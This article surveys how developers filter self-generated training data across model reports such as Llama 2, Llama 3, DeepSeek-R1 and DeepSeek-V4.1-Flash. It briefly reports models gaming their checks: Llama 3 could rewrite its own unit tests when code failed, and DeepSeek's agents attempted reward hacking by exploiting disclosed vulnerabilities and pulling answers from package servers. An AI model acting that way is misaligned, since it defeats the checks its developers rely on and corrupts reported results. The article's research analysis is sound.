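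Meta trained each version of Llama 2-Chat, up to the third, only on answers from the version before it. The models improved overall, but the third was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier rounds to the training data. *Llama 2* reports that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but gives no figures.

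This agrees with the experiments in which accumulating data worked better than replacing it. Each version of Llama 2 was also trained from the base model, so its chat skills depended on what the new training set contained. Keeping old answers helps only if the reward model scores a better old poem above a new one. The evidence that rhyming got worse is Meta's own reading of the outputs. The reward models and prompts also changed between versions, so the old answers may not account for all of the recovery.

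### Llama 3 and two filters that failed

In each of Llama 3's six post-training rounds, Meta sampled answers from the best recent model, sometimes choosing a different model for a particular skill. Meta then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the selected answers and other data, and applied DPO using the latest human comparisons.

Another filter kept a training example if its reward was in the top quarter or if a Llama model gave it full marks. The two scores often disagreed, so accepting a high score on either one made the filter much looser. If the Llama model gave full marks to 40% of examples, regardless of their reward, the combined filter would keep 55%.

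In the ideal case, six rounds of best-of-10 equal one round of best-of-1,000,000, or 12.8 nats of KL divergence. In the earlier example based on Gao and colleagues' law, this would cut the gold score from its peak of 1.00 to 0.38. Llama 3 probably moved much less. Its filtered answers were only part of the training data (18.8% of the multilingual fine-tuning set, for example), and Meta retrained the reward model with new human comparisons in every round. For Llama 2, Meta checked its reward models against a separate one trained on public data, found no sign that the scores were diverging, and suggested that the repeated updates might be the reason.

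*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also describes two failures. In the first, Meta had Llama models give code samples one point for correctness and one for style, and kept only the samples that earned both. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because the filter removed too many of the hardest prompts. Meta kept the standard but revised some of the answers to the hardest prompts until they passed.

Meta's second failure was training its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on the model's own programming answers, which didn't help and sometimes made the model worse. Meta then required the code to pass automatic checks and unit tests, and gave the model the error messages so it could try again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after revision. The model wrote the unit tests itself and could change them when its code failed, which weakens this filter.

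*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that filtering by rejection sampling brought minimal gains for the computation it needed. The model's developers found that a strong judge was vital and that publicly available models could struggle to pick the best answer.

### DeepSeek-R1 and limits on the reward model

DeepSeek used rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning. The model wrote several answers to each reasoning prompt, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. It checked some answers with rules and used an older model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare others with a reference answer. It also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 627,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added about 178,000 others, such as writing and factual questions. Most examples contained only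 one question and one answer, which *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges may limit the model in longer conversations. I-SHEEP's largest model had this problem after training on similar data.

DeepSeek avoided trained reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking. For general tasks, it used them only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps, since longer use risked reward hacking. DeepSeek thus scheduled when the reward model's score was used, which limits how far the policy can move toward the reward model's mistakes.

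Another schedule loosened the KL penalty. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek replaced the reference model, from which the penalty measures distance, with the latest policy. R1-Zero, an earlier model trained without any fine-tuning, ran for 10,400 steps, or 26 such periods. If each period had fully optimised the same reward, the policy could have moved as far as it would under a single penalty 26 times weaker.

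### Temperatures that rise and fall

Developers have both raised and lowered the sampling temperature. When Meta drew 10 to 100 answers per prompt from Llama 2 after RLHF, the best answers received the highest reward at a temperature between 1.2 and 1.3. Meta concluded that the temperature needs readjusting as training progresses. DeepSeek lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 for R1's second reinforcement learning stage because higher values produced incoherent text.

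The training methods may explain the difference, because best-of-n can discard the incoherent answers that a high temperature produces, while GRPO uses the whole group in its update. But filtering doesn't remove every risk of sampling at high temperatures. For Llama 3's multilingual answers, Meta chose temperatures at random between 0.2 and 1 in early rounds, then fixed the temperature at 0.6 for the last round. High temperatures had made some answers more creative but had also caused unnatural switching between languages.

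### Choosing problems by how often the model solves them

More recent reports mostly describe changes in the difficulty of the problems. According to *Magistral* (2025), the French developer Mistral made its training data harder as its model improved, by removing problems the model had completely solved and bringing back difficult ones filtered out earlier. Mistral also raised the length at which it began penalizing answers, from 16,000 tokens to 24,000 and then 32,000, and halved the batch size twice, so the effect of the harder problems can't be separated from that of these other changes.

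*SlimSearcher* (2026) describes a web search agent whose developers ran each query four times and kept only queries with at least one success and one failure. From the successful runs for each remaining query, they kept the one that used the fewest resources. Discarding a query permanently after a few early failures can waste useful data. If the model solves a query 5% of the time, it has an 81% chance of failing all four runs, and the query would be lost even if the model could later learn from it.

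The fix is to remeasure difficulty as the policy changes. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small model whose developers favoured problems with a pass rate near 50%. Before each wave of training, they tested the current policy on a sample of problems and shifted the data toward areas where the policy was weaker. As with Reinforce-Rej, the fixed target moves training from easier to harder problems as the policy improves.

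How much prompt difficulty matters seems to depend on the task. *QUBRIC* (2026) compared prompts from three ranges of pass rates, measured before training, using a judge to score responses against written criteria. The table shows scores on ArenaHard, a test of chat models, and PLawBench, a legal benchmark.

| Pass rate of the prompts kept | Training examples | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | PLawBench |
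| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | – | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| 10–30% | 3,500 | 69.9 | 35.1 | 41.7 |
| 20–50% | 8,000 | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| 40–60% | 7,600 | 70.3 | 37.1 | 42.9 |

The hardest range had less than half as much data as the others, which may explain its weak ArenaHard results. The other two had similar amounts of data, and each did better on one of the benchmarks.

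A difficulty filter may help most when the available problems are too hard. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) used a second model to predict the policy's chance of solving each candidate problem. Choosing problems by these predictions helped in two settings where the average chance was about 40%, but not in three where it was between 54% and 70%. In the first two, the filter removed many of the problems on which every answer was wrong. The researchers then predicted a gain in a new setting with an average chance of 39%, and accuracy reached 42.0% with the filter and 40.9% without it. In a later setting where the average chance was also below 50%, the filter produced no significant gain.

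### DeepSeek's 2026 models

DeepSeek's accounts of post-training for its 2026 models don't describe a score cutoff that changes between rounds. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialist models with fine-tuning and GRPO, then combining them by on-policy distillation. In distillation, a student model generates answers and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for each next token. The student can learn from poor answers as well as good ones, so this step doesn't need a cutoff.

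For tasks without a simple answer check, DeepSeek replaced the usual reward models with the policy itself, which judges answers against written criteria. Reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek reports robust scoring with only a few human labels. But the standard can shift whenever the policy changes, as it could with the majority votes that collapsed in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment.

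*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes essentially all of its post-training gains to better data and training environments, with no new algorithm. DeepSeek trains models to create tasks and rewards them when the tasks are difficult and free of serious flaws. Other agents try to solve the programming tasks, and a repair agent adjusts tests that are too easy or too hard. Each reinforcement learning run gives DeepSeek new evidence about whether its tasks still work. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, V4.1-Flash solved 74.2% of tasks, compared with 54.4% for V4-Flash. V4.1-Flash also had a larger, newly trained base model, so this difference can't confirm DeepSeek's explanation.

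DeepSeek frequently saw its agents attempt reward hacking during training. Some exploited recently disclosed software vulnerabilities or obtained answers from servers that supply software packages. To prevent this, DeepSeek restricts what the agents can access.

Training can also favour some answers unintentionally. In V4.1-Flash's training, each update starts once enough answers have arrived, so short answers, which finish first, dominated the early batches. DeepSeek can discard some of these short answers to keep the model from overfitting to them.

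### Alternating filtered fine-tuning with reinforcement learning

A short stage of fine-tuning can add skills that reinforcement learning isn't producing. When the reward for *Limite 1B* stopped rising at the end of the second reinforcement learning run, its developers added two such stages. The training data included solutions from two stronger models to problems in its weakest areas, a small set of proofs, and some of the policy's own solutions to limit how far the policy moved. Because it used solutions from other models, this was not pure self-training.

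*EvolveSearch* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning to teach Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching the web, without using solutions from a stronger model. In each round, the model trained with GRPO on 8,000 new questions, making 16 attempts at each. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 otherwise, so a cutoff of 0.7 kept only correct attempts. For each question, the filter selected the remaining attempt with the most searches and added it to a pool of those from earlier rounds. The original model was then fine-tuned on the 2,000 attempts in the pool with the most searches before starting the next round of reinforcement learning.

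The table compares this method with reinforcement learning alone on the same questions. It shows average accuracy in per cent on test questions from the four datasets used in training and from three others.

| Round | Training datasets, RL only | Training datasets, alternating | Other datasets, RL only | Other datasets, alternating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 74.5 | 74.2 | 51.6 | 51.5 |
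| 2 | 74.9 | 75.1 | 52.7 | 53.6 |
| 3 | 73.8 | 76.2 | 53.2 | 53.7 |

The largest advantage was 2.4 points in the third round, and about half of it came from one dataset where performance declined with reinforcement learning alone. The alternating method also used additional training and restarted from the original model, so the filter may not explain the whole advantage.

Zhang and colleagues tested the filter's rules with equal amounts of data. They used 2,000 fine-tuning examples in each case, followed by reinforcement learning on 8,000 questions, and found that every rule helped, including the reward cutoff. They didn't vary the cutoff between rounds.
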